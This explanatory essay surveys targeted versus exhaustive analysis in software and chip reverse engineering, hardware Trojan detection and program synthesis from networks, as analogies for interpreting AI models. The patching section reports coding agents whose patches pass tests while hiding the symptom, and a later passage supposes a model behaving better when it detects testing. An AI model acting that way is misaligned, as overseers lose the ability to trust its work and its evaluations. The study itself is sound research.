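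### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's second competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025 and let teams use language models. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, contrasts the simplified binaries of the first competition with the real open-source software of the second. The competing systems had the source code this time, so they did not have to decompile anything.

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the final using the competition's records and the seven finalists' code. The systems worked without human help for about 143 hours. The 48 scored tasks used 24 projects written in C or Java, ranging from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines. Organizers had planted 63 flaws, most of them newly written so that the language models could not have seen them in training. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

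Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the shares were 37% and 25%. DARPA also says the systems analyzed 54 million lines of code. The 24 projects contain only about 10 million, so DARPA probably counted a project again each time it appeared in a task.

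The advertised cost of about $152 per task needs similar care. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives total spending of $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. At $152 each, that implies about 2,400 successes, many of which must have come from different systems working on the same flaw. The spending comes to about $6,600 for each distinct planted flaw that the systems found.

A system could earn up to 2 points for an input that triggered a flaw, up to 6 for a patch, and up to 1 for judging correctly whether a reported flaw was real. It could gain or lose up to 7 by linking results that concerned the same flaw. Faster submissions earned more points, except for these links. Systems earned no points for explaining what a program did or for showing that part of it had no flaws.

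The winner, Team Atlanta, ran several independent bug finders that shared promising inputs, along with eight patching agents. It stopped trying to patch a bug as soon as any agent produced a patch that passed the checks. It scored 171 of its 393 points for patches and 80 for inputs that triggered bugs. Trail of Bits, in second place, divided the work into fixed steps and used language models only where conventional tools were not enough. Theori, in third place, organized its whole system around a list of suspected flaws.

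The organizers also narrowed the search in 32 of the 48 tasks by asking only about flaws in a recent change to the code. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary fuzzing under ideal conditions could find 34 of the planted flaws. The competing systems found 22 of the others. Fifteen of those were in the narrower tasks, where a language model could read the change and work out an input that would expose the flaw.

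The final scores are a weaker measure of analytical ability than they seem, because several systems crashed or stopped working partway through. Some of these failures probably happened because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that reliably applied standard techniques would have finished in the top three.

The systems also found real flaws that nobody planted. DARPA first reported 18. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 across 10 projects, and the systems patched 12 of the 25. Finding these flaws is better evidence that such systems are useful for auditing widely used software. But nobody knows how many real flaws these projects contained, so we can't calculate what share the systems found.

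### Patches that pass the checks

Zhang and colleagues also tested two patching agents outside the competition, giving them an input that triggered each planted flaw. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, produced 53 patches that compiled, stopped the failure and passed the project's own tests, but experts judged 20 of them wrong. A simpler agent produced 57 such patches, and experts judged 26 wrong. The more accurate finalists in the competition got 16% to 21% of their patches wrong. The tests used models from 2025, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

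Some of the wrong patches hid the symptom. For example, an agent might stop an endless loop by limiting how many times it could repeat, without correcting the error that caused it. Another patch prevented a crash in an image library but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colors, which the library's tests did not detect. An AI agent that explains a neural network could similarly be right that removing a component stops some bad behavior but wrong about why the behavior occurs.

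### How human experts choose what to read

Professional software reverse engineers are selective too. In *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda summarizes a call with Itay Yona, an expert in the field. Nanda had imagined that the goal was to decompile a whole program back to source code. Yona explained that this is rarely the goal, is extremely hard, and would usually waste a lot of time.

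Yona starts by running the program on many inputs and guessing how a programmer would have written it, then looks for small clues that distinguish between the guesses. For example, few parts of an ordinary program multiply fractional numbers a lot, so if a block of code does and the image-handling code calls it, the block is probably decompressing an image. The analyst can label it and move on. Beginners more often trace every detail from the bottom up, and never stopping is a common mistake.

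This shortcut may not work as well on neural networks. Programs usually store images and other inputs in standard formats, as Yona pointed out, whereas researchers have to work hard to find out how a network represents anything.

Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, watched 16 reverse engineers retrace a recent project. Fifteen began by listing the program's text strings and calls to outside functions to get an overview. They then scanned the parts that looked relevant, formed and tested hypotheses, and used the results to decide what to scan next. Thirteen tested hypotheses by running the program under chosen conditions. They read code line by line only when it was simple or when running it was difficult. One analyst, who suspected that some malware used a well-known encryption method, ran the malware and a public implementation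 of the method on a file of zeros and compared the outputs.

A study this small can describe what experts do but not how common or effective it is. All the participants were looking for vulnerabilities or analyzing malware, and those jobs end when the analyst has found what they need. Their habits are good evidence that selective reading is efficient for these jobs, but little evidence about whether full understanding is possible.

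The time people need to read code also explains much of this selectivity. In an earlier experiment that Votipka and colleagues cite, people took an average of 39 minutes to answer questions about pieces of decompiled code shorter than 150 lines. At 150 lines per 39 minutes, one person would need more than ten working years to read 4.9 million lines. AI agents can divide up that much reading, so they have less reason to skip code. Human experts already depend on similar automation, because their tools process the whole binary before the experts choose which parts to read.

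### A kernel with a proof for every behavior

Researchers have exhaustively analyzed one important program, the seL4 kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a flaw in it can undermine everything else on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel's C code always behaves as its specification requires.

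The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification states what each request to the kernel does, but not how. The executable specification adds the algorithms and data structures, and the third description is the C code itself. One description refines another if it allows only behavior that the other also allows. Klein and colleagues proved that the C code refines the executable specification, which refines the abstract one. The C code therefore never does anything the abstract specification rules out, whatever requests a faulty or malicious program makes.

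| Part of the project | Size | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Design, prototype and C code | 8,700 lines of C | 2.2 person-years |
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines | 4 person-months |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | about 20 person-years, including 9 on general tools and methods |

People wrote the proof, and a theorem prover checked every step. Much of their effort went into more than 150 invariants, statements about the kernel's data that must stay true as it runs. One simple invariant is that every backward link leads to the right item in a list whose items point both forward and backward. To prove it, the team had to show that no kernel operation breaks such a list, including operations unrelated to lists.

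This is why exhaustive analysis doesn't divide neatly into independent pieces. At one point the team added a large set of features, which changed about 12% of the existing prototype code and added another 37%. Extending the proof to cover them took about 32% as much effort as the team had already put into verification.

Verification also found many defects that ordinary use had missed. Student projects and an effort to adapt the kernel to another processor had revealed 16 defects in the C code before the team began verifying it in earnest, and verification revealed another 144.

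Even for this proof, Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the hardware and 600 lines of assembly code were correct. The proof also leaves out the code that starts the system, so Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, puts the verified part at 7,500 lines of C. The seL4 project has since extended the proof to the binary, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. A proof of this kind can't show that the specification describes what users want, and the specification may not be detailed enough to reveal every way information could leak.

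The abstract specification, together with the invariants, comes close to a complete explanation of the kernel. It covers every request, and Klein and colleagues describe it as a third the size of the C code and easier to reason about. But they wrote it while designing the kernel, and they simplified the kernel to make the proof feasible, for instance by keeping interrupts mostly disabled while it runs. Researchers explaining a trained network have to find a description after training, and nobody designed the network to be easy to describe.

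Size is another obstacle. Klein and colleagues estimated that verifying another similar kernel would take about 6 person-years. A program of 4.9 million lines would take about 3,400 person-years, even if the effort grew only in proportion to the code. AI could supply that labor, but somebody would still have to decide what the specification should say.

### Finding one flaw or ruling out all of them

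We can show that a program has a flaw by finding one input on which it fails, but to show that it has none, we need to know something about every input.

A search for flaws can therefore skip most of the program and stop at the first one it finds. But when the goal is to find every flaw, small failure rates compound, as they did when decompilers worked on whole files. At the AI Cyber Challenge's detection rate of 86%, a search would find all of ten independent flaws only about 22% of the time, and the people running it wouldn't know whether it had missed any.

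A search may also miss a flaw because of how it was run. One planted flaw crashed its program only on the second run, so systems that ran each input once discarded inputs that exposed it. The competition also included 13 reports of possible flaws, five of them false. Three teams approved a report when they had an input that seemed to match it, but they had no comparable evidence for rejecting one, since failing to find an input doesn't prove that none exists. Another team used a language model to judge the reports and got 10 of the 13 right, but the model's answers didn't prove whether the flaws were real.

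An assurance that an AI model will never do some dangerous thing is a claim about every input. Targeted analysis can refute it with a single example but can't establish it. Establishing it doesn't necessarily require a complete explanation of the model. Abstract interpretation, for instance, can prove that a program never divides by zero on any input without showing what the program is for. But proving even one such property may require reasoning about most of the program, as the seL4 team found with simple invariants.

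Many practical decisions don't require such strong assurance. A developer might accept a model that fails rarely if other safeguards limit the harm, and fixing each flaw that targeted analysis reveals makes failure less likely. This is a strong argument for the targeted approach when flaws are accidental and testing resembles real use. The argument is weaker when somebody has hidden a flaw where testers are unlikely to look, as an attacker might do in a chip, or when a model behaves better because it detects that it is being tested.

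## Blind trials and recovered designs in chip reverse engineering

Researchers can take a chip apart and recover its netlist, the list of its logic gates and the wires between them, without help from the designer. In a blind trial, researchers found 37 of 40 hidden changes by comparing chips with their design files. Working out what an undocumented chip does has been much harder and still depends on people.

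### From chip to netlist

A logic gate takes in one or more bits and outputs one bit. A chip's lowest layer contains up to billions of transistors, which form the gates, and wires in the metal layers above connect the gates. Designers choose most gates from a library of a few hundred standard cells, ready-made layouts that can each appear thousands of times on one chip.

*From Silicon to Netlist and Beyond* (Karadağ, Klix et al., 2026), a survey of 187 papers, divides the recovery of a netlist into five stages. Analysts remove the package, usually with acid, and then strip away the chip's layers by etching, polishing or bombarding them with ions. They photograph each layer with a scanning electron microscope. Each image covers only a small area, so software joins overlapping images of each layer. It then lines up the layers and marks the transistors, wires and vias (vertical connections between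 layers). Finally, it identifies the gates, often by comparing them with a reference picture of each cell type, and follows the wires from gate to gate.

The process usually destroys the chip, and mistakes carry over from one stage to the next. A speck of dust can hide a gate, and uneven polishing can erase part of a layer, so an error-free netlist requires several copies of the chip. Karadağ and colleagues think people will still have to correct the software's output. Most of the published work covers chip generations introduced between 1999 and 2010. Companies and government agencies may be ahead of it, but they publish little.

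Some chips can be reverse engineered without a microscope. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) contains general-purpose logic that a configuration file turns into a particular circuit, so anyone who can obtain and decode the file can recover the netlist.

### What seven gates compute

Like a binary, a netlist is an exact description without the names and structure that made the original design readable. Suppose an analyst finds these seven gates, with inputs p, q, r and s:

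g₁ = p XOR q  
g₂ = p AND q  
g₃ = r XOR s  
g₄ = r AND s  
g₅ = g₂ XOR g₃  
g₆ = g₂ AND g₃  
g₇ = g₄ OR g₆

AND gives 1 if both inputs are 1, and OR gives 1 if at least one is. Only g₁, g₅ and g₇ lead out of the block.

The first clue is the block's three pairs of gates, each an XOR gate and an AND gate with the same two inputs. Such a pair adds two bits. The XOR gate gives the last digit of the sum, and the AND gate gives the carry. The carry from the first pair, g₂, goes into the third. This structure suggests an adder for two-digit binary numbers.

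The analyst next has to put the digits in order. In an adder, the lowest digits can affect every digit of the result. Here p and q can affect all three outputs, but r and s can affect only g₅ and g₇, so p and q are probably the ones digits and r and s the twos digits. The lowest output is g₁, because it depends on only two inputs. The other two outputs depend on all four inputs, so the analyst has to try both orders. One of them gives this hypothesis:

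(p + 2r) + (q + 2s) = g₁ + 2g₅ + 4g₇

Each pair of gates gives an equation that helps to prove it:

p + q = g₁ + 2g₂  
r + s = g₃ + 2g₄  
g₂ + g₃ = g₅ + 2g₆

By substitution, the left side of the hypothesis equals g₁ + 2g₅ + 4(g₄ + g₆). If g₄ is 1, then r and s are both 1, which makes g₃ and therefore g₆ equal to 0. So g₄ and g₆ are never both 1, and the OR gate's output, g₇, equals their sum. The hypothesis therefore holds for all 16 inputs. The other order fails because, with p = q = 1 and r = s = 0, it would give 1 + 1 = 4.

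Analysts automate this last step with equivalence checking. A solver looks for an input on which the block and a known function differ. If it proves that none exists, the block computes that function. This works even for an adder of two 32-bit numbers, which has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs.

We now know that the block adds two numbers but not what they represent, as with the decompiled `add_life` function. We can't even tell which digits belong together, since the sum would be the same if p and s formed one number and q and r the other. The analyst has to find out from the surrounding circuit. The example also leaves out the difficult step of picking these seven gates out of a netlist that may contain hundreds of thousands.

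### Recovering registers, blocks and states

Analysts often begin with flip-flops, which each store one bit between ticks of the chip's clock. A register is a group of flip-flops that together store one number. Its flip-flops usually share control signals, receive data from the same registers and send data to the same registers. The DANA algorithm, published in 2020, uses these similarities to repeatedly split and merge groups of flip-flops, then decides the final grouping by majority vote.

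In *LADA*, Xu and Pagliarini (2026) improved on DANA by also using the positions of flip-flops on the chip, since design software tends to place flip-flops from the same register close together. They tested both methods on open-source designs, where they could look up the real registers. The nine designs in DANA's benchmark have between 151 and 22,203 flip-flops. The scores below measure how well the recovered groups match the real registers, and 1 is a perfect match.

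| Designs | DANA | LADA |
|---|---|---|
| DANA's 9 designs, with clock gating | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 60 other designs, with clock gating | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DANA's 9 designs, without clock gating | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 60 other designs, without clock gating | 0.53 | 0.57 |

Clock gating saves power by stopping the clock signal to registers that are not in use. Flip-flops in the same register then tend to share a clock wire, which makes them much easier to group. Xu and Pagliarini note that clock gating is common, so the higher scores are relevant to real chips. But the drop without it shows how much both methods depend on shared clock wires, a side effect of the design process. LADA's gain was also smaller on the 60 other designs, perhaps partly because Xu and Pagliarini had tuned it on the first nine. DANA already did well on about half of the 60, which left less room for improvement.

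Another approach trains a graph neural network, which takes a network of connected items as its input, to label the gates. One such system, GNN-RE, uses each gate's connections and the types of gates within two steps of it to predict what kind of block it belongs to, such as an adder or a multiplier. According to *Embracing Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Security* (2022), GNN-RE labels more than 80% of gates correctly. *AppGNN* (2022) lists seven of GNN-RE's datasets, which have between 14,288 and 51,472 gates and combine a few kinds of arithmetic block.

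An unfamiliar chip may contain blocks unlike any in the training data, and its blocks may not have clear boundaries. *Wrong Code, Right Structure* (2026), which builds on GNN-RE, gets correct training labels by keeping module boundaries intact when software first turns the design into gates. In real chips, the software often merges logic across these boundaries to save space or time. Karadağ and colleagues criticize tests on netlists without such merging and note that almost all methods assume an error-free netlist. They could reproduce the main results of only seven of the 187 papers, mostly because researchers had not published the necessary code or data.

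Control logic is harder still. Much of it consists of state machines, in which a few flip-flops store the stage a task has reached and gates compute the next stage. For example, two flip-flops could store 00 for "idle", 01 for "load" and 10 for "calculate". To extract a state machine, analysts look for flip-flops whose values feed back into themselves, then work out which state follows each combination of state and input. But forty flip-flops allow about a trillion states, so the method works only if analysts can separate the state machine from the rest of the circuit.

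### An undocumented chip in the iPhone 7

Klix, Albartus and colleagues (2023), in *Stealing Maggie's Secrets*, worked from a netlist to an explanation of an FPGA in the iPhone 7. They knew from leaked circuit diagrams, the phone's software and Apple's patents that the chip helped control the phone's vibration motor, but not how. They found its configuration file in the publicly available software and decoded it into 5,046 gates and other components. In 36 places, a wire had no source or no destination, and they later repaired these by hand.

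They then broke up complicated gates and removed duplicates, which left 5,496 gates. Automatic methods assigned 59% of these to registers, arithmetic blocks and multiplexers (switches that select one of several inputs). Manual work raised the share to 83%.

The usual methods for extracting state machines failed because they are designed for control logic that forms small, separate loops. In this chip, one loop contained more than 5,000 gates, each able to influence all the others. Klix and colleagues therefore put a small adapter board between the chip and the phone, recorded the signals going in and out, and replayed them in a simulation of the netlist. This let them trace the calculations by hand without first understanding the control logic. Four units that multiply and add did nearly all the arithmetic. The team rewrote the units' operations as a short program and checked its outputs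 against the recordings.

The team lacked the expertise to interpret this program, so they gave it to a specialist in signal processing. The program contained standard filters and a feedback controller that corrects the motor's movement, for example to imitate the click of a home button that doesn't move. They also recovered the exact numerical settings.

This is a good precedent for producing an explanation without the original design. But the team already knew roughly what the chip was for, and they could not use the recordings to confirm how it would behave on signals the phone never sent. The chip was also tiny compared with a modern processor.

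Klix and colleagues then tested more general versions of their tools on six other designs. Using equivalence checking, they identified the function of 94% of the carry chains, the rows of linked components that pass carries from one digit to the next. The share of ordinary gates they could identify as arithmetic this way averaged 32%, ranging from 1% to 91%, and was lowest in designs with a lot of control logic, such as processors.

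In *HAL*, Speith, Langheinrich and colleagues (2025) describe an open-source framework that combines DANA with tools for simulation, equivalence checking and finding encryption circuits. The framework has no single accuracy score, because an analyst chooses which tools to use and interprets the results. Karadağ and colleagues found only manual expert analysis for the last step, which is working out what a recovered algorithm is for. Neuroscientists also had a full wiring diagram of the 6502, a processor from the 1970s, but the methods they tried on it still failed.

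### A blind trial with 40 changes

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip that might leak a secret key or let an attacker switch the chip off. Many companies design chips but pay outside factories to make them, so someone at a factory could alter a design before production. A company that trusts its own design files can check for Trojans by comparing the finished chips with those files.

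Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested this on four real chips from successive generations, labeled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometers. They couldn't alter the finished chips, so Moos, who had designed them, changed the design files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. This creates the same kind of mismatch as altering the chips would. For each chip, the red team removed four logic cells from the file and replaced six others with different cells. The blue team had to find the changes without knowing what or where they were.

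The blue team removed silicon from the back of each chip and photographed only the lowest layer, where the cells are. Where the file showed an empty filler cell, their software checked the image for vias, which only a working cell should have. The software compared each remaining cell with an example of the type named in the file.

| Chip | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms |
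|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

Only about one alarm in 15 was real, but checking 554 alarms was much easier than checking 3.4 million cells. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. Imaging took 23 to 53 hours per chip, and the software then took two to five hours.

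The trial is strong evidence that a trusted reference is valuable. The blue team didn't trace the wires, produce a netlist, or need to know what any part of the chips did. As a result, their method would miss a Trojan that changed only the wiring or was already in the trusted design.

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, later reanalyzed the images. For each type of cell, they combined up to 50 examples into an accurate map of its vias, then checked whether each cell on the chip fitted another type's map better than its own. The method found all 24 replaced cells. It reduced false alarms for replaced cells on the 28-nanometer chip from 343 to 91. On the 65-nanometer chip, false alarms rose from 6 to more than 5,000 because the software mistook bright spots in the images for vias. Several team members had also worked on the original trial,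 so this was not a new blind test.

Dorschel and colleagues also found a weakness that the original trial could easily have missed, because its red team had chosen the locations of its changes at random. Some cells with opposite functions look practically the same from the back of the chip. For instance, a buffer passes on its input and an inverter reverses it, but some buffers and inverters on the 28-nanometer chip had identical patterns of vias. They showed that swapping two such cells in a processor design would give every program the highest level of access, though they did not manufacture the altered design.

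Designers can make inspection more reliable by leaving out cells that look alike. A 28-nanometer design grew in area by only 0.013% when Dorschel and colleagues excluded the nine cell types that formed indistinguishable pairs. An attacker could still swap in one of these cells, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced.

### Searching without a reference

Without a trusted design, an analyst has to decide what counts as suspicious. Speith and colleagues demonstrate this on an encryption circuit with a Trojan. HAL finds the circuit, recovers its registers and draws the connections between them. The register that holds the secret key has a direct connection to the output, which it shouldn't have in a sound design. The analyst then examines the connection by hand and finds that the circuit leaks the key when it receives a particular message.

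This search relies on the analyst's knowledge of how encryption should work, which serves as a partial specification. An unwanted connection would be much harder to recognize in a circuit whose purpose nobody knew. The researchers also knew the Trojan was there, so the demonstration doesn't show how often such a search would succeed.

Published detection rates are also hard to interpret. Many studies use public benchmarks such as Trust-Hub, which researchers made by inserting Trojans into open designs. Critics object that many of these circuits are small and the Trojans artificial. A detector could score well by learning the habits of the people who made the benchmark, but miss a Trojan designed to avoid detection.

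Neural networks present the same problem as a chip with a perfect netlist but no design file. The closest substitute for a design file is an earlier version of the same model. Comparing the two versions could help find what further training changed, although training often changes a large share of the weights slightly, rather than 40 parts out of 3.4 million. The comparison wouldn't explain what the two versions have in common.

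For a single component, researchers could use a known function as the reference, as the analyst did with the seven gates. But addition was easy to guess, and nobody has a comparable library of the functions a large language model might have learned.

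## Experiments in program synthesis from examples and from networks

Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that meets a specification. It could make up for the lack of a library of known functions, because it can generate candidates automatically. Researchers have used it to turn small trained networks into short programs. The method works when a short program exists and the network has learned it cleanly, but nobody has shown that a large language model meets these conditions.

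### Proposals and counterexamples

Suppose we want a program that returns the larger of two whole numbers, a and b. The specification is that the result m must satisfy three conditions:

m ≥ a  
m ≥ b  
m = a or m = b

Counterexample-guided synthesis divides the work between a synthesizer and a checker. The synthesizer proposes the shortest program that is right on every example collected so far. The checker then looks for a counterexample, an input on which the proposal breaks the specification. If it finds one, it adds that input to the examples and the synthesizer tries again. If programs may use a, b, 0, 1, addition and "if … < … then … else …", the search could go like this:

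| Proposal | Counterexample (a, b) | Proposal returns | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| b | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| a + b | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| if 0 < a then a else b | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| if a < b then b else a | none | | |

A solver can prove that the last proposed program is correct for every pair of whole numbers, so five examples were enough to find a correct program.

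Without a specification, the checker cannot prove a proposal correct. With only the first four examples, the search would have stopped at the fifth proposal, which is wrong. Many functions can fit the same examples. A yes-or-no function of ten bits has 1,024 possible inputs, so 100 different examples leave the answers for 924 inputs undetermined, and about 10²⁷⁸ functions fit.

Synthesizers usually choose among the programs that fit the examples by preferring short ones. There are only about two million programs of 20 bits or fewer. A program that is wrong on half of all inputs would pass 100 random tests with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so almost certainly none of them would pass. But a program that is wrong on 1% of inputs would pass 37% of the time. A short program that fits many examples is therefore probably right about most inputs, but it may still be wrong about rare ones.

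FlashFill, which Microsoft added to Excel in 2013, made synthesis from examples available to ordinary users. If someone types "Ada" next to "Lovelace, Ada", Excel looks for a text-editing program that produces the same result and applies it to the other rows. Both "take what follows the comma" and "take the last three letters" fit this example, so FlashFill relies on built-in preferences to choose between them.

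The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. DreamCoder, a research system from 2021, reduced this problem by working on many tasks together. When the same code appeared in several solutions, DreamCoder made it a new building block, which shortened later programs. It also trained a neural network to predict which blocks a task would need.

Language models can now write whole programs directly, usually from a description in words. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) gave models the rules and source code of simple video games and asked for Python programs that play them. On the game Asterix, the program by Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, scored 31.5. By July 2026, a program by GPT-5.6 Sol scored 301. Researchers can use such scores to rank programs, but a high score doesn't prove that a program is correct.

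### Extracting programs from recurrent networks

A synthesizer can rule out more candidates if it is also given the steps that led to each output. *The Shape of a Program* (2026) studies this version of the problem, in which the synthesizer must find a program that reproduces the recorded states of an unknown program. A neural network's activations are a similar record, but nobody has labeled what they represent.

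Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI Black Box*, built a system called MIPS that works out such labels and writes a Python program. It applies to recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time. At each step, the network computes a new state h from the previous state and the current input x, then computes an output y from the new state:

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)  
yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

MIPS first searches for the smallest network that can learn the task perfectly. Even this network's weights look random, because many sets of weights produce the same behavior. For example, we could double every state and halve the weights that read it without changing any output. MIPS uses this freedom to put the weights into a simpler form, then rounds those that are within 0.01 of a whole number.

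Next, it tries to turn the states into whole numbers or bits. Suppose the state takes only the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. They all differ by multiples of 1.5, so we can write

h = 1.5k + 0.2

where k is 1, 2, 4 or 5. MIPS then makes a table of how k changes with each input. If an input of 1 takes k from 1 to 2, an input of 2 takes it from 2 to 4, and another 1 takes it from 4 to 5, the formula k + x fits the whole table. If the output is always k, the network computes a running total.

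If the states form four clusters instead, MIPS treats them as two bits. It tries every way of assigning the bits to the clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four, so this step quickly becomes impractical.

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks with lists of whole numbers or bits. They counted a task as solved only if the program was 100% accurate. MIPS solved 32 tasks and GPT-4 Turbo solved 30, with 19 in common. MIPS alone solved 13, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and neither solved the remaining 19.

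We can't tell from this comparison which approach is better. GPT-4 Turbo had three attempts at each task but saw only one list of ten inputs and the matching outputs, whereas each network trained for at least 10,000 steps on batches of 4,096 examples. Current language models are also much stronger than GPT-4 Turbo.

The success rate of 52% is more relevant to interpretability, but it probably overstates how often MIPS would work on other networks. Michaud and colleagues chose many tasks that they expected the networks to learn easily, and dropped any that the network did not learn perfectly. Many of the networks were tiny, and for 16 tasks a single number was enough to hold the state.

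MIPS failed for two main reasons. In some networks, the states were too noisy or distorted to convert cleanly, which put a few wrong numbers in the table. A person could still see the right formula, but MIPS needed an exact fit. Other networks, trained on tasks that involved finding a majority, stored information as continuous quantities, which MIPS could not handle.

One of the extracted programs adds binary numbers digit by digit and carries, as people do on paper. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a tool for proving programs correct, to show that the program adds binary numbers of any length. They had to do some of this work by hand. The proof covers only the program, so the network could still make mistakes on numbers longer than those it was tested on.

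### Extracting programs from transformers

One way to extend this work to transformers is to redesign them to be easier to read. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) built a transformer that keeps each variable separate, which prevents superposition. Its attention heads only copy values from one position to another, and small subnetworks do arithmetic on two values at a time. During training, the choices of what to copy and combine gradually become all-or-nothing.

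Zhang and colleagues extracted fully accurate programs for 20 of 24 tasks with whole numbers, compared with 21 for MIPS. They also extracted close approximations for five tasks with continuous quantities, which MIPS could not attempt. They excluded tasks whose rules their formula-fitting tool could not express.

For the larger of two successive inputs, the extracted program simplifies to

max(xₜ, xₜ₋₁) = xₜ₋₁ + ReLU(xₜ − xₜ₋₁)

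where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When Zhang and colleagues removed the arithmetic subnetworks and trained the network again, it learned to find the larger value with an attention head and copy it. A synthesizer that saw only inputs and outputs could not have told which method either network used.

Most transformers don't have such a readable design. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova et al., 2026) extracts programs from small, ordinary transformers with one to four layers. The method first translates the network into a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The translation is exact if every step that rescales the network's activations can be replaced with a linear one, but it can be enormous because it lists every path that information could take through the layers. The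 method then removes every part that has little effect on the output and replaces tables of numbers with simple named operations where possible.

One four-layer network had learned to find the most frequent character in a string. Its translation was 16,201,616 lines long, and Huang and colleagues reduced it to three lines. The short program calculates each character's share of the string and picks the character with the largest share. For a network that copies strings, the method recovered the look-back-and-copy mechanism from the earlier ABABA example.

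Huang and colleagues could extract programs only from networks that generalized to longer inputs than those in their training. They trained the networks on inputs shorter than 50 characters and tested them on lengths up to 150. Networks generalized on eight algorithmic tasks and 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules), and the method extracted programs for all eight tasks and nine of the languages. Huang and colleagues suggest that the networks that failed to generalize rely on rules of thumb that no short program captures. This is plausible, but the method also failed on five languages where the network did generalize, so a failure doesn't prove that there is no short program.

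The standard for success was also lower than for MIPS. Huang and colleagues accepted a program if it matched the network's answers on at least 90% of test inputs, so some of their programs are not complete explanations. They think that a whole language model is unlikely to be a simple program, because its training data are so varied, but that it may contain short programs for particular tasks.

### Programs for the attention heads of language models

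Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, looked for programs that predict the behavior of attention heads in real language models with up to about three billion parameters. For each head, they showed examples of its attention to Claude Sonnet 4 and asked for a Python function that would predict from the text which words the head attended to. They scored each function, showed Claude the function's best and worst results, and asked for one revision. They obtained programs for 1,664 heads in four models for about $150.

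The score compares the head's real attention A with the predicted attention Â:

overlap = sum of min(A, Â) / sum of max(A, Â)

If a head divides its attention 80% to 20% between two words and the program assigns all of its attention to the first, the overlap is 0.8 / 1.2, or 67%. The best available programs averaged roughly 60% to 80% overlap in the three models that generate text, and less in the fourth, BERT.

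These programs are weak explanations of individual heads. For 96% of the heads in GPT-2, the best program was one Claude had written for a different head. Many of the best programs were very simple and mostly attended to the first word. When Hayes and colleagues replaced a quarter of the heads with programs, the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, rose by as little as 16%. But in one model, TinyLlama, deleting those heads did no more harm than replacing them. The programs also predict only which words a head attends to, not what it does with the information from those words, and they leave out the layers of ordinary neurons.

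### Language models that read weights directly

Language models can also try to read a network's weights without a special extraction method. Goworek and colleagues tested this on a network that plays the game Breakout, whose weights GPT-6 Astra had written directly instead of training them. They gave Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 the weights and the game's rules but did not let them run the network. Both models wrote Python programs that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Both also identified that the network predicts where the ball will land and moves the paddle there.

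This network was unusually easy to interpret because only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero and its neurons acted like on/off switches. Training normally makes nearly every weight nonzero. Goworek and colleagues also trained networks on three new games. Astra could identify where things were on the board but mostly not how the games worked.

Models often fill such gaps with guesses. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers, without tools. It correctly inferred from the stored statistics that one network had been trained for about three steps. But it mistook networks trained on pictures of fast food for ones trained on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle photos, and a satellite image classifier for an animal classifier. Most of these results come from single runs, but Kundu (2026),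 in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, found a similar pattern with repeated trials. In all 15 runs on small language models, Claude Opus 5.5 found the attention heads that copy earlier text, but it always guessed that the training text was English, even when it was Python code or romanized Japanese.

The largest test so far also shows a gap between constructed and trained networks. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, gave Astra 1,461 problems that involved building, changing or analyzing small networks, and let it write programs to help. Astra solved all 478 problems about networks with constructed weights and about three quarters of the problems involving trained weights, which accounted for 241 of its 243 failures.

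Newer models are closing this gap quickly. Astra solved 13 of 30 problems from tasks that had been especially hard for it, and its successor, Astra 6.2, solved 29. But these problems require a particular answer or change, so the results are better evidence about targeted analysis than about complete explanation.

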